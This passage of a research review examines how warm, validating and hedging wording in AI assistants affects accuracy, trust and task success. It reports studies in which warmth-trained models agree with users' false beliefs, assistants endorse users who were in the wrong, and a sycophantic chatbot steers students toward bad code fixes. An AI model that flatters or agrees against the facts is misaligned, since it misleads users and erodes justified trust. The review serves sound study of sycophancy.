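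To check that the training worked, the researchers collected answers to 1,500 other prompts and scored their warmth automatically. The score compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" and similar phrases with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they used the models from that point. Human raters also found the retrained models' answers warmer than the originals'.

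The original and warm models then answered questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories, as well as questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human marks. On plain questions, the warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

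The paper's summary gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages for plain questions are all below 10 points, so that range presumably describes particular models or harder conditions. The researchers made the conditions harder by adding a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the assistant or reasons for asking. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

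| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the assistant | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made the gap 60% larger than it was for plain questions, while anger and happiness had no clear effect. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives a subtler example on a page about the study. Most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

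### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers looked for other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but after adjusting for length, the increase in errors was still 7.0 points, down from 7.4.

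In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, errors rose by at most 3 points or fell by as much as 13, and the cold models always made fewer errors than the warm ones. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers was therefore not harmful in itself.

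The warm rewrites may still have changed more than tone. The researchers compared 50 of them with the originals. If GPT-4o softened corrections in some of the others, the models would have learned to do the same. The cold rewrites can't rule this out, because asking GPT-4o to be direct wouldn't lead it to soften anything. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

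The experiment's main limitation as evidence about formulaic preambles is that it changed how the models wrote entire answers, not just their openings. The rewriting instructions also asked for empathy specific to the user's situation, which is close to the opposite of stock sympathy. The researchers did not compare identical answers with and without a sympathetic opening, or test whether such an opening makes a model's next sentences less accurate. Such an opening might do so because a model writes each token based on the ones before it, but "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" commits the model to much less than "You're right", which is hard to follow with a correction.

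The researchers also tested warmth without fine-tuning by giving three of the original models the same style instructions at the start of each conversation. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, but when users suggested a wrong answer it dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. A company could therefore make its assistant less accurate just by instructing it to be warm, although Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the size of the effect in commercial products is unknown.

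## Experiments on empathetic and validating wording, liking and trust

A warmer assistant may make more mistakes and still please its users. In many studies of warm wording, people read replies to someone with a problem and rate how empathic each one is. They usually rate AI replies higher than human ones. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the hired writers' replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the three models' averages were between 4.14 and 4.20. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. All 19 of its effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled difference of 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a review of healthcare studies in which 13 of 15 favoured AI. Both exceptions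 concerned dermatology, and the raters were standing in for patients.

Telling people that a reply came from AI lowers its rating. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about emotional situations in their own lives. AI wrote all the replies, but participants rated the ones labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but that recipients felt less heard once they realised a message came from AI.

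One explanation, from the Association for Psychological Science article *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that empathy takes a person's time and attention but requires no sacrifice from a chatbot. In the same article, psychologist Mark Thornton explains the high ratings of unlabelled replies by suggesting that a model learns from the supportive writing of millions of people, so its reply resembles an average of theirs with the worst lapses removed. If he is right, this averaging could also make AI replies similar to one another.

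Neither result isolates the effect of a preamble. AI and human replies differ in advice, length, questions and personal stories as well as sympathy, and any of these could explain a higher rating. The labelling experiments keep the wording the same and change only what readers believe about the writer. They do suggest that ratings of unlabelled replies overstate how empathic an assistant seems in ordinary use, because its users know they are talking to a machine.

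### The same correction after three apologies

In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 participants watched a simulated chat in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot gives a reservation time in the wrong time zone, cites an article that does not exist, or suggests nursing and teaching to a woman who likes problem-solving and teamwork. Participants then chose between two replies that differed only in the apology before the correction.

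The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, such as the chatbot's failure to account for the time zone. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm, such as "I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion and inconvenience." Each participant saw all three pairs of apologies for each of the three mistakes. The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model and, because they made three comparisons for each mistake, lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017.

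| Mistake | Most preferred | Second | Least preferred | Significant differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reservation time | Explanatory | Empathic | Rote | All three |
| Gender bias | Empathic | Explanatory | Rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory | Empathic | Rote | None |

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall. About half of those who chose one said they liked having an explanation. In the gender-bias scenario, however, the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. The most common complaint about empathic apologies, made by 14% of those who rejected them, was that they contained unnecessary information. A few found them patronising. Of those who chose the rote apology, 61% said they liked that it was short and direct.

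Participants who enjoyed casual chat with chatbots more were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Their odds of choosing it rose by about 15% with each extra point on a seven-point scale of enjoyment. Those who thought chatbots had less capacity to think and feel were also more likely to choose it, so people can like a sympathetic phrase without believing the chatbot feels anything.

The experiment closely tests a preamble, but every reply contained an apology, so it can't show whether people would have preferred the correction alone. Length may also have mattered, since the apologies for the reservation had 2, 18 and 14 words and the shortest was the least preferred. Each combination of mistake and apology used only one text, so a different explanation of the gender bias might have done better. The sympathy also followed a real mistake and mentioned its likely consequences, whereas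 stock sympathy could precede almost any answer. Above all, choosing one apology over another measures liking rather than trust. Participants did say whether they would trust the chatbot next time, but only for each kind of mistake, not for each apology.

### Praise from an assistant that agrees

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of an assistant based on GPT-4o and measured trust afterward. Two versions praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and two avoided praise and emotion. Within each pair, one version adopted the user's opinion and the other kept presenting both sides. All four had the same information about self-driving cars, and conversations averaged about six minutes.

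Participants found agreement more authentic when it came without praise. The table shows average authenticity on a seven-point scale.

| | Adopts the user's opinion | Presents both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.033), so the effect of agreement depended on whether the assistant praised the user. But judging by the standard errors, neither row's difference would clearly be significant on its own. Twenty-six participants whose assistant both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one of them compared the assistant to a "yes man". Some people who received agreement without praise thought they had won the argument.

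Sun and Wang conclude that praise combined with agreement lowers trust, but their results connect praise to trust only through other measures. Praise raised social presence, the sense of contact with someone, from 3.56 to 4.10, and participants who reported more social presence also reported more trust. Multiplying these two relationships gives an indirect effect of 0.16 points on trust in the assistant's competence, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.32. However, the effect of agreement on trust through authenticity was less positive when agreement came with praise. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the paper does not report average trust for each version, so the overall effect of praise is unclear. Participants also rated presence, authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so someone who simply liked the assistant might have scored it higher on all three.

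The difference in praise between versions may have been too weak as well. When participants rated how complimentary, warm and encouraging the assistant was, the versions with praise averaged 4.97 and those without averaged 4.81. People may already find a polite assistant warm without "excellent point!" The experiment provides better evidence that praise can make agreement look insincere than that praise alone changes trust.

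### Human-like tone

A larger set of choices suggests that people prefer a less personal tone. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, developed a score that uses the language model GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said":

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \ln\frac{P(\text{he or she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}$$

The reply "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" has little human-like tone. "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" has much more, and it opens with a stock pleasantry and a hedge. The score for human-like tone belongs to the same family as the one Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used to check that their retrained models had become warmer.

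Across five preference datasets with more than 400,000 examples, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. In PRISM, preferred replies averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08, so the ratio of probabilities was about 4% lower for preferred replies. But people who said hello preferred a more human-like response, such as "Hi! How can I help you?"

This seems to conflict with the Arena analysis by Chen and colleagues, in which positive answers beat neutral ones. But a reply can be enthusiastic without sounding like an individual speaking, and the correlation between HumT and a similar score for warmth was only 0.45. Some of the apparent dislike of human-like tone may also be a dislike of bad answers, because the comparison in *HumT DumT* did not adjust for which model wrote each reply, and its Arena data include some weak early models. In one rejected reply, Dolly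 answered a question about its age with "i am 30 years old".

For a more direct test, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 500 preference pairs in which the preferred reply was less human-like. They then chose 500 new prompts on which the retrained model's tone was clearly less human-like than the original's, and three people judged each pair of replies. The retrained model's reply won 40% of the time and the original's 36%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Readers who preferred the retrained model often said its replies were less wordy or more to the point, while others preferred the original for being friendly and engaging. Removing the pleasantries therefore had no clear effect on the replies' popularity, although the training could also have changed the information in them.

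The researchers also noticed that some of the answers counted as correct in the chat section of RewardBench, the general test of reward models, open with preambles. The preferred answers are more human-like on average than the rejected ones, and in one example a reply that begins "Sure, I can help with that!" is preferred to one that answers directly. A reward model could score well on that section by favouring such openings.

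### Reassurance and endorsement

In personal advice, validating wording often comes with endorsement of what the user did. Wu and colleagues cite three experiments from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*), which mainly varied endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four conflicts. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an assistant that did or did not endorse what they had done.

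In the first experiment, an endorsing reply raised participants' belief that they were right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points. The effects were smaller in the live conversations, at 1.03 and 0.49 points. Participants also trusted the endorsing assistants more and were more willing to use them again. In a preprint covering two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that endorsement raised quality ratings by about 9% in both.

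The first experiment also varied tone. Half of its 804 participants read a warm, human-like reply and half read a neutral, machine-like one, with endorsing and non-endorsing versions of each. Tone had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship, and it did not significantly change the effect of endorsement. A small effect of tone remains possible, since even the estimated effect of endorsement had a margin of error of about 0.3 points. But the result suggests that removing "I completely understand how you feel" from the replies of an assistant that still sided with the user would not solve the main problem.

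The increases in trust and preference remained after the researchers adjusted for style. People were therefore still drawn to endorsement when the wording was neutral, but we cannot tell from this result whether warm wording alone raises trust.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. The label did not significantly affect how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People may therefore find a reply less empathic when they know it came from AI but still be persuaded by its verdict.

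### How validation affects expectations of other people

The non-endorsing replies in the vignettes agreed with people who thought the participant was wrong, so criticism in those replies, as well as validation in the endorsing ones, may have contributed to the difference. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared an assistant that affirmed the user's views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Its five studies used GPT-4o and had 3,075 participants in total.

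Both assistants had the same instructions on tone and formatting. But because GPT-4o tends to validate users anyway, the researchers used a second call to the model to remove validating or affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. The two assistants therefore differed in reassuring words as well as in agreement, and either could explain why someone felt better after the affirming replies.

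In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two assistants. The affirming assistant received ratings 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising participants' strengths, but both assistants received practically the same ratings for useful information and advice.

In another study, 592 participants had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the problem with a friend, partner or relative. The affirming assistant made them expect that it would take more effort for that person to understand them, although the effect was small (0.18 standard deviations). It also made them feel more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

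In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming assistant, compared with the neutral one, did not increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict or make them less willing to consider that person's perspective. This is a reason to suspect that critical replies caused part of the difference found in the *Science* experiments, though it is not a failed replication, because those experiments used different measures.

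When 500 people tried affirming, neutral and challenging assistants without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Mixed results from support and coaching chatbots

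Empathy has less consistent effects in chatbots that people use for a practical purpose. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed people who used a chatbot to become more physically active. The empathetic version tended to do better than the plain one on step counts, perceived usefulness and trust, but participants may have found it slightly worse for relieving stress (p = 0.089, significant only under the study's looser threshold of 0.1). The researchers concluded that empathy did not consistently change how participants saw the chatbot.

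*Collective Voice* (2025) compared two chatbots built to support people with eating disorders. They offered similar coping strategies, but one spoke as someone who had recovered and the other was more directive. Several participants felt that the first chatbot understood them emotionally but were cautious about trusting its information. One participant asked it exactly what it had been through, received vague answers and concluded that it might not really understand. Some people preferred the directive chatbot when their willpower was low. The comparison is useful because the advice was similar, but an invented history of recovery is a much larger change than a sympathetic first sentence.

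Outside healthcare, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbots whose language expressed different attitudes, levels of authority and styles of reasoning. Neither trust (p = 0.06) nor perceived empathy differed significantly across the eight. In a separate analysis, participants trusted pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less than optimistic ones. Wording explained less than 2% of the variation in trust.

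Agreement does not always produce the most trust either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before joining an online discussion. Those with a balanced chatbot gave it an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for a chatbot that agreed with them and 4.56 for one that opposed them. The balanced and agreeing chatbots both scored significantly higher than the opposing one. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement can seem insincere, and suggests that an assistant can avoid taking the user's side without losing their trust.

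Scripted sympathy may also mean little when it comes from a person. Ashktorab and colleagues count an apology that a customer-service operator reads from a script, such as "Sorry for the delay," as a rote apology. Drawing on philosophical work about apologies, they argue that a rote apology may be polite after a minor problem but insulting after serious harm, because it does not show that the speaker has considered what happened. Their experiment tested only chatbots, so it does not show whether customers react to a scripted person in the same way. They also cite earlier research in which an apology with an acknowledgement and explanation did more for trust than compensation alone, although compensation gave more immediate satisfaction.

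### What the trust scales measure

These results disagree partly because researchers define trust differently. Sun and Wang separate cognitive trust, or how reliable and informed the assistant seems, from affective trust, which is based on feelings of care and attachment. One statement used to measure affective trust is that the assistant "would respond caringly" if the user shared a concern. An assistant that opens with "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" could score higher on that statement without seeming any more accurate. The indirect effect of praise through social presence was larger for affective trust (0.27 points) than for cognitive trust (0.16), although the intervals overlap.

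*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) measured trust through both behaviour and self-report as 100 people completed tasks with a model. People whose model agreed with false claims trusted it 58% of the time and reported less trust after the tasks, while those with an ordinary model reported more. Agreement on facts that users can check seems to affect trust differently from agreement about a personal conflict, where nobody shows users that the assistant is wrong.

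Studies also differ in when participants answer the questions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants rated a chatbot after every two exchanges while the researchers changed its warmth and competence, or two kinds of empathy, in three steps. Repeated ratings can show changes within a conversation, but frequent questions about warmth may also make people notice it more.

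| Study | How the researchers measured trust | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and Wang | Scales for competence, care and intention to keep using the assistant | After one conversation |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | One statement about trusting the chatbot's next answer | After each kind of mistake |
| *Flattering to Deceive* | Actions during tasks, and self-reported trust | During, before and after the tasks |
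| *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* | Shortened Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Weekly |
| *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* | Seven-point ratings | After every two exchanges |

A one-point rise means different things on different scales. A rise in affective trust may mean that users feel cared for, while a rise in cognitive trust means that they expect the answers to be right. Only cognitive trust would give them a reason to act on medical or legal advice, and it would be a problem if a sympathetic opening raised it without improving the advice.

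### Ratings after repeated use

Ratings of a single reply can't show whether people tire of an opening when it is repeated. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of the five studies, following 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in the three AI groups were asked to complete 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, so those who finished had at least 84 turns with the same assistant. A fourth group had no assigned assistant.

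People felt more understood by the affirming assistant than by the neutral one from the start. Over the three weeks, this feeling increased slightly in both groups, and more steeply with the affirming assistant, with no sign in this measure that people were tiring of reassurance. Mood and certainty stayed flat or declined a little. By the end, people were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the affirming assistant as to friends and family.

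In this longer study, people with the affirming assistant became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with others. The assistant's replies seem to have changed their standard for feeling understood, and a questionnaire after a single conversation would probably not have detected this.

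The coaching researchers also found that people's view of the chatbot improved modestly over time. But repeated use may have no effect on some measures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using an assistant repeatedly without feedback did not change how much people relied on it.

The three-week study is the best evidence here against the idea that people quickly tire of validation, but it does not test repeated stock phrases. The researchers told the assistant to affirm users' views but did not tell it to begin every reply the same way. Participants also discussed personal problems, where reassurance is more welcome than in routine requests. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three assistants. However, the researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing, so participants had more reason than ordinary users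 to keep using an assistant they found tiresome.

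## Experiments on hedging, reliance and task success

Researchers test whether people end up with the right answer, which a trust questionnaire can't measure, by giving them questions with known answers, letting them use an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and recording when they follow it. Most such experiments that vary the opening of an answer have tested hedges. A few have tested assistants that validate mistaken ideas.

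### Informative and boilerplate hedges

Unlike boilerplate hedges, which appear regardless of accuracy, informative hedges appear more often when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Both can use the same words, so telling them apart requires comparing the hedges with the errors.

In a hypothetical example, two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and hedge 30 of their answers. One hedges mainly on its errors, and the other hedges at random. A user looks up every hedged answer, always finds the correct one, and accepts every unhedged answer.

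| Invented data | Informative hedges | Boilerplate hedges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 6 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 9% | 30% |
| Correct answers after the user's checks | 94 | 79 |

The user checks 30 answers in both cases. With the second assistant, checking 30 answers at random would also have caught about nine errors, so the hedges did not help the user find errors.

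### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an early experiment with boilerplate hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For two groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge, whether or not the answer was right. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

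| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer matched the assistant's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the assistant's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the assistant (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
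| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement, confidence and willingness to use the assistant, and significantly raised accuracy. General hedges mostly had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. People with no assistant did best, because the assistant was wrong half the time.

The assistant's poor accuracy probably also explains why random hedges helped. When half the answers are wrong, almost anything that makes people more suspicious will improve their results. The suspicion also seems to have spread to answers without hedges. People who saw first-person hedges were correct on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw one.

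An assistant that is usually right would be a different matter. Among people who saw general hedges, a hedge went with a fall in accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the assistant was right, and a rise from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong. If the assistant is right on a share *q* of questions, adding a hedge changes accuracy by

$$15.2(1-q) - 11.7q$$

percentage points. The result is zero when *q* is about 0.57. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the hedge would cost about 9 points. With first-person hedges, the break-even point is roughly 70%. This is only a rough projection, since people may treat a more accurate assistant differently, and the comparison between whole groups showed no loss on the questions the assistant got right.

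When Kim and colleagues asked when and why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the two hedging groups said it had trouble with the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability or had been instructed to add a caveat to medical answers. They were closer to the truth, but users who share that suspicion have less reason to check the answer.

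### Hedges matched to errors

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested hedges that were perfectly informative. Participants played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent. In a first test, 25 people saw only the start of each answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on hedged openings about 10% of the time, and on both confident openings and plain ones such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. An assistant that never hedges may therefore seem sure of everything.

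Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds, saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after each decision. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players could not get a positive score by always relying on Marvin or always looking answers up.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
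| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

In the group where Marvin hedged on every wrong answer and no right one, people made the right choice 97% of the time over all 50 rounds. Hedging on right answers did more harm at first than stating wrong answers confidently, but people recovered once Marvin hedged only on wrong answers again. People who had been given confident wrong answers did not fully recover, and they also became more likely to rely on hedged answers, although all of those were wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which must have raised the averages. Looking something up also carried no penalty in the game, whereas outside it takes time.

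The hedges that models write fall somewhere between these two designs. Zhou and colleagues instructed nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, and 53% of the confidently worded answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The wording was somewhat informative, but a user who trusted every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, though about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used, so their hedges were of little use for judging accuracy. All these models are now old, and they hedged because the researchers asked them to.

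Training can also add hedges for reasons of style. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that describes images, on pairs ranked by a model judge. Uses of "appears to be" and its variants rose from 649 to 1,252 on one test, and hedging increased on all three tests. The researchers think the model picked up the judge's stylistic preference. Fein and colleagues, in contrast, found that reward models penalized hedges, so whether training adds or removes them may depend on who or what does the ranking. Fine-tuning can also make hedges more informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a method by Eikema and colleagues (2025) that made a model's hedges match its uncertainty more closely.

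### Later experiments

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) followed up Kim and colleagues' experiment, replacing hedging phrases with visual displays of uncertainty. The study used 192 people and eight medical questions, and half the assistant's answers were again wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the most uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw the same answers with no uncertainty display.

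None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Highlighting words raised agreement with the assistant from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about as much when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. Scores for each reasoning step made people less confident in their own answers but also less likely to search the web (25% of cases instead of 34%), perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed to improve accuracy partly because the model's estimates understated its uncertainty. The experiment shows that adding uncertainty information doesn't reliably make people more careful, but it didn't test phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

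Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

People also adjust for how common hedges are in a language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, bilingual speakers saw trivia answers in English and in another language. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart. Models hedge more in Japanese, but the speakers discounted those hedges, so the extra caution did not make them safer. Readers who regard a hedge as ordinary politeness may see little reason to check the answer.

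### Appropriate reliance

Kim and colleagues' results show why high trust is a poor sign of success. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the assistant but more accurate in their answers. One participant called the assistant "very non-committal" and did not feel able to trust it. A company that judged the hedges by satisfaction or repeat use might remove them, even though they helped people avoid errors. A company could also make the opposite mistake and keep a style that increases errors, as warmth did in the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained.

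Agreeing with an AI doesn't by itself show that trusting it was justified. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions into four outcomes by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

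Appropriate reliance is the share of decisions that are either correct adherence or corrective override:

$$\text{appropriate reliance} = \frac{\text{correct adherence} + \text{corrective override}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

When a question has only two possible answers, this share equals the person's accuracy, but its two parts are still worth reporting separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no hedges followed the assistant on 88.5% of the questions it got right and overrode it on 33.0% of those it got wrong. First-person hedges raised the override rate on wrong answers to 47.8% without lowering the rate at which people followed right ones. That second rate would have fallen if the hedges had just made people reject right and wrong answers alike.

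People who never saw the assistant's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, so much of the 80.9% agreement in the group without hedges might have occurred anyway. To separate reliance from coincidence, some experiments ask for an answer before and after the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design to measure how often people switch to the AI's answer, how often they switch to a correct one, and how accurate they are after initially disagreeing with the AI. Kim and colleagues did not ask for a first answer because they had chosen questions that most people could not answer unaided.

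### Novices and a validating chatbot

Evidence on task success with validating assistants is thinner. Yang and colleagues, who traced sycophancy through training, cite a problem-solving experiment as evidence of its harms. In that experiment, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions from a separate model that had seen the solutions. The researchers instructed only one to be sycophantic, so the other tended to correct mistakes.

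The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (everything fixed). Students improved the program by an average of 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Individual results varied widely, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

The students relied on both chatbots about equally often, but they spent significantly more time acting on bad advice when using the sycophantic one. Counting how often they followed advice would therefore have missed the harm. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that did not exist, received encouragement and irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The corrective chatbot did not always help, as another student ignored its accurate advice and later rated it as unreliable.

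Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots, and 17 of the 24 students described no difference related to agreement. Some blamed their own questions for the poor results. The students did, however, rate the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for improving the program. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference in perceived reliability.

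The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of validating words alone, because the sycophantic chatbot also gave worse advice. On test questions that contained a misconception, a model judge rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating than the corrective one in 90% of comparisons and more accurate in 23%. The corrective chatbot could also open with stock praise and still give the student the help they needed. In the paper's illustration, it begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", while the sycophantic one calls the student's insight "well-founded". Some students said an upbeat tone encouraged them to ask questions, while others had come to treat it as a warning that a chatbot might be wrong.

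### Reading time and missed information

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a sympathetic or validating preamble on task success. Isolating it would require people to complete a task using the same advice, with and without the preamble. The experiments on hedges come closest, and they include some measurements of time.

Kim and colleagues found that questions took about 23 seconds longer when the answer began with a general hedge, averaging 2.23 minutes rather than 1.84. First-person hedges added about 11 seconds, which was not statistically significant. These times include searching and thinking, so reading the hedge probably does not account for most of the extra time. The delay is worthwhile if the hedge prompts someone to check a wrong answer, but not if the hedge is boilerplate on a right one. Average time did not differ significantly between the groups that saw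 hedges and the group that did not, and Villavicencio and colleagues found no effect of their displays on completion time.

Preambles take little time to read. The 34-word preamble to the letter about the dripping tap would take about nine seconds at 240 words a minute. Someone who met a similar opening in 20 answers a day would spend just under three minutes on them. Missing a deadline or a dose further down the answer would be more serious, but researchers do not seem to have measured whether preambles cause this.

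Repetition may also make caveats easier to ignore. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of live warnings about chatbot risks, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they were repeated. Direct evidence about stock disclaimers is weak. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people about short passages on medicine, finance and AI, some with a disclaimer such as "This is general information, not medical advice." Making the disclaimer more prominent did not significantly change how much people said it had influenced them. But people gave the disclaimer an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5 even for passages that didn't have one, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for passages that did, so the question was a poor measure of its effect. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and made them more confident in what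 it said. A caveat that readers take as a sign of honesty could therefore make them less careful, although this small survey can't show how often that happens.

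## Users' reports of condescension and a developer's response

An answer can be correct and useful and still make the reader feel talked down to. Tests of reliance and task success don't measure that feeling, and neither do most of the trust questionnaires described so far. The main evidence comes from comments participants wrote during experiments and complaints users posted unprompted.
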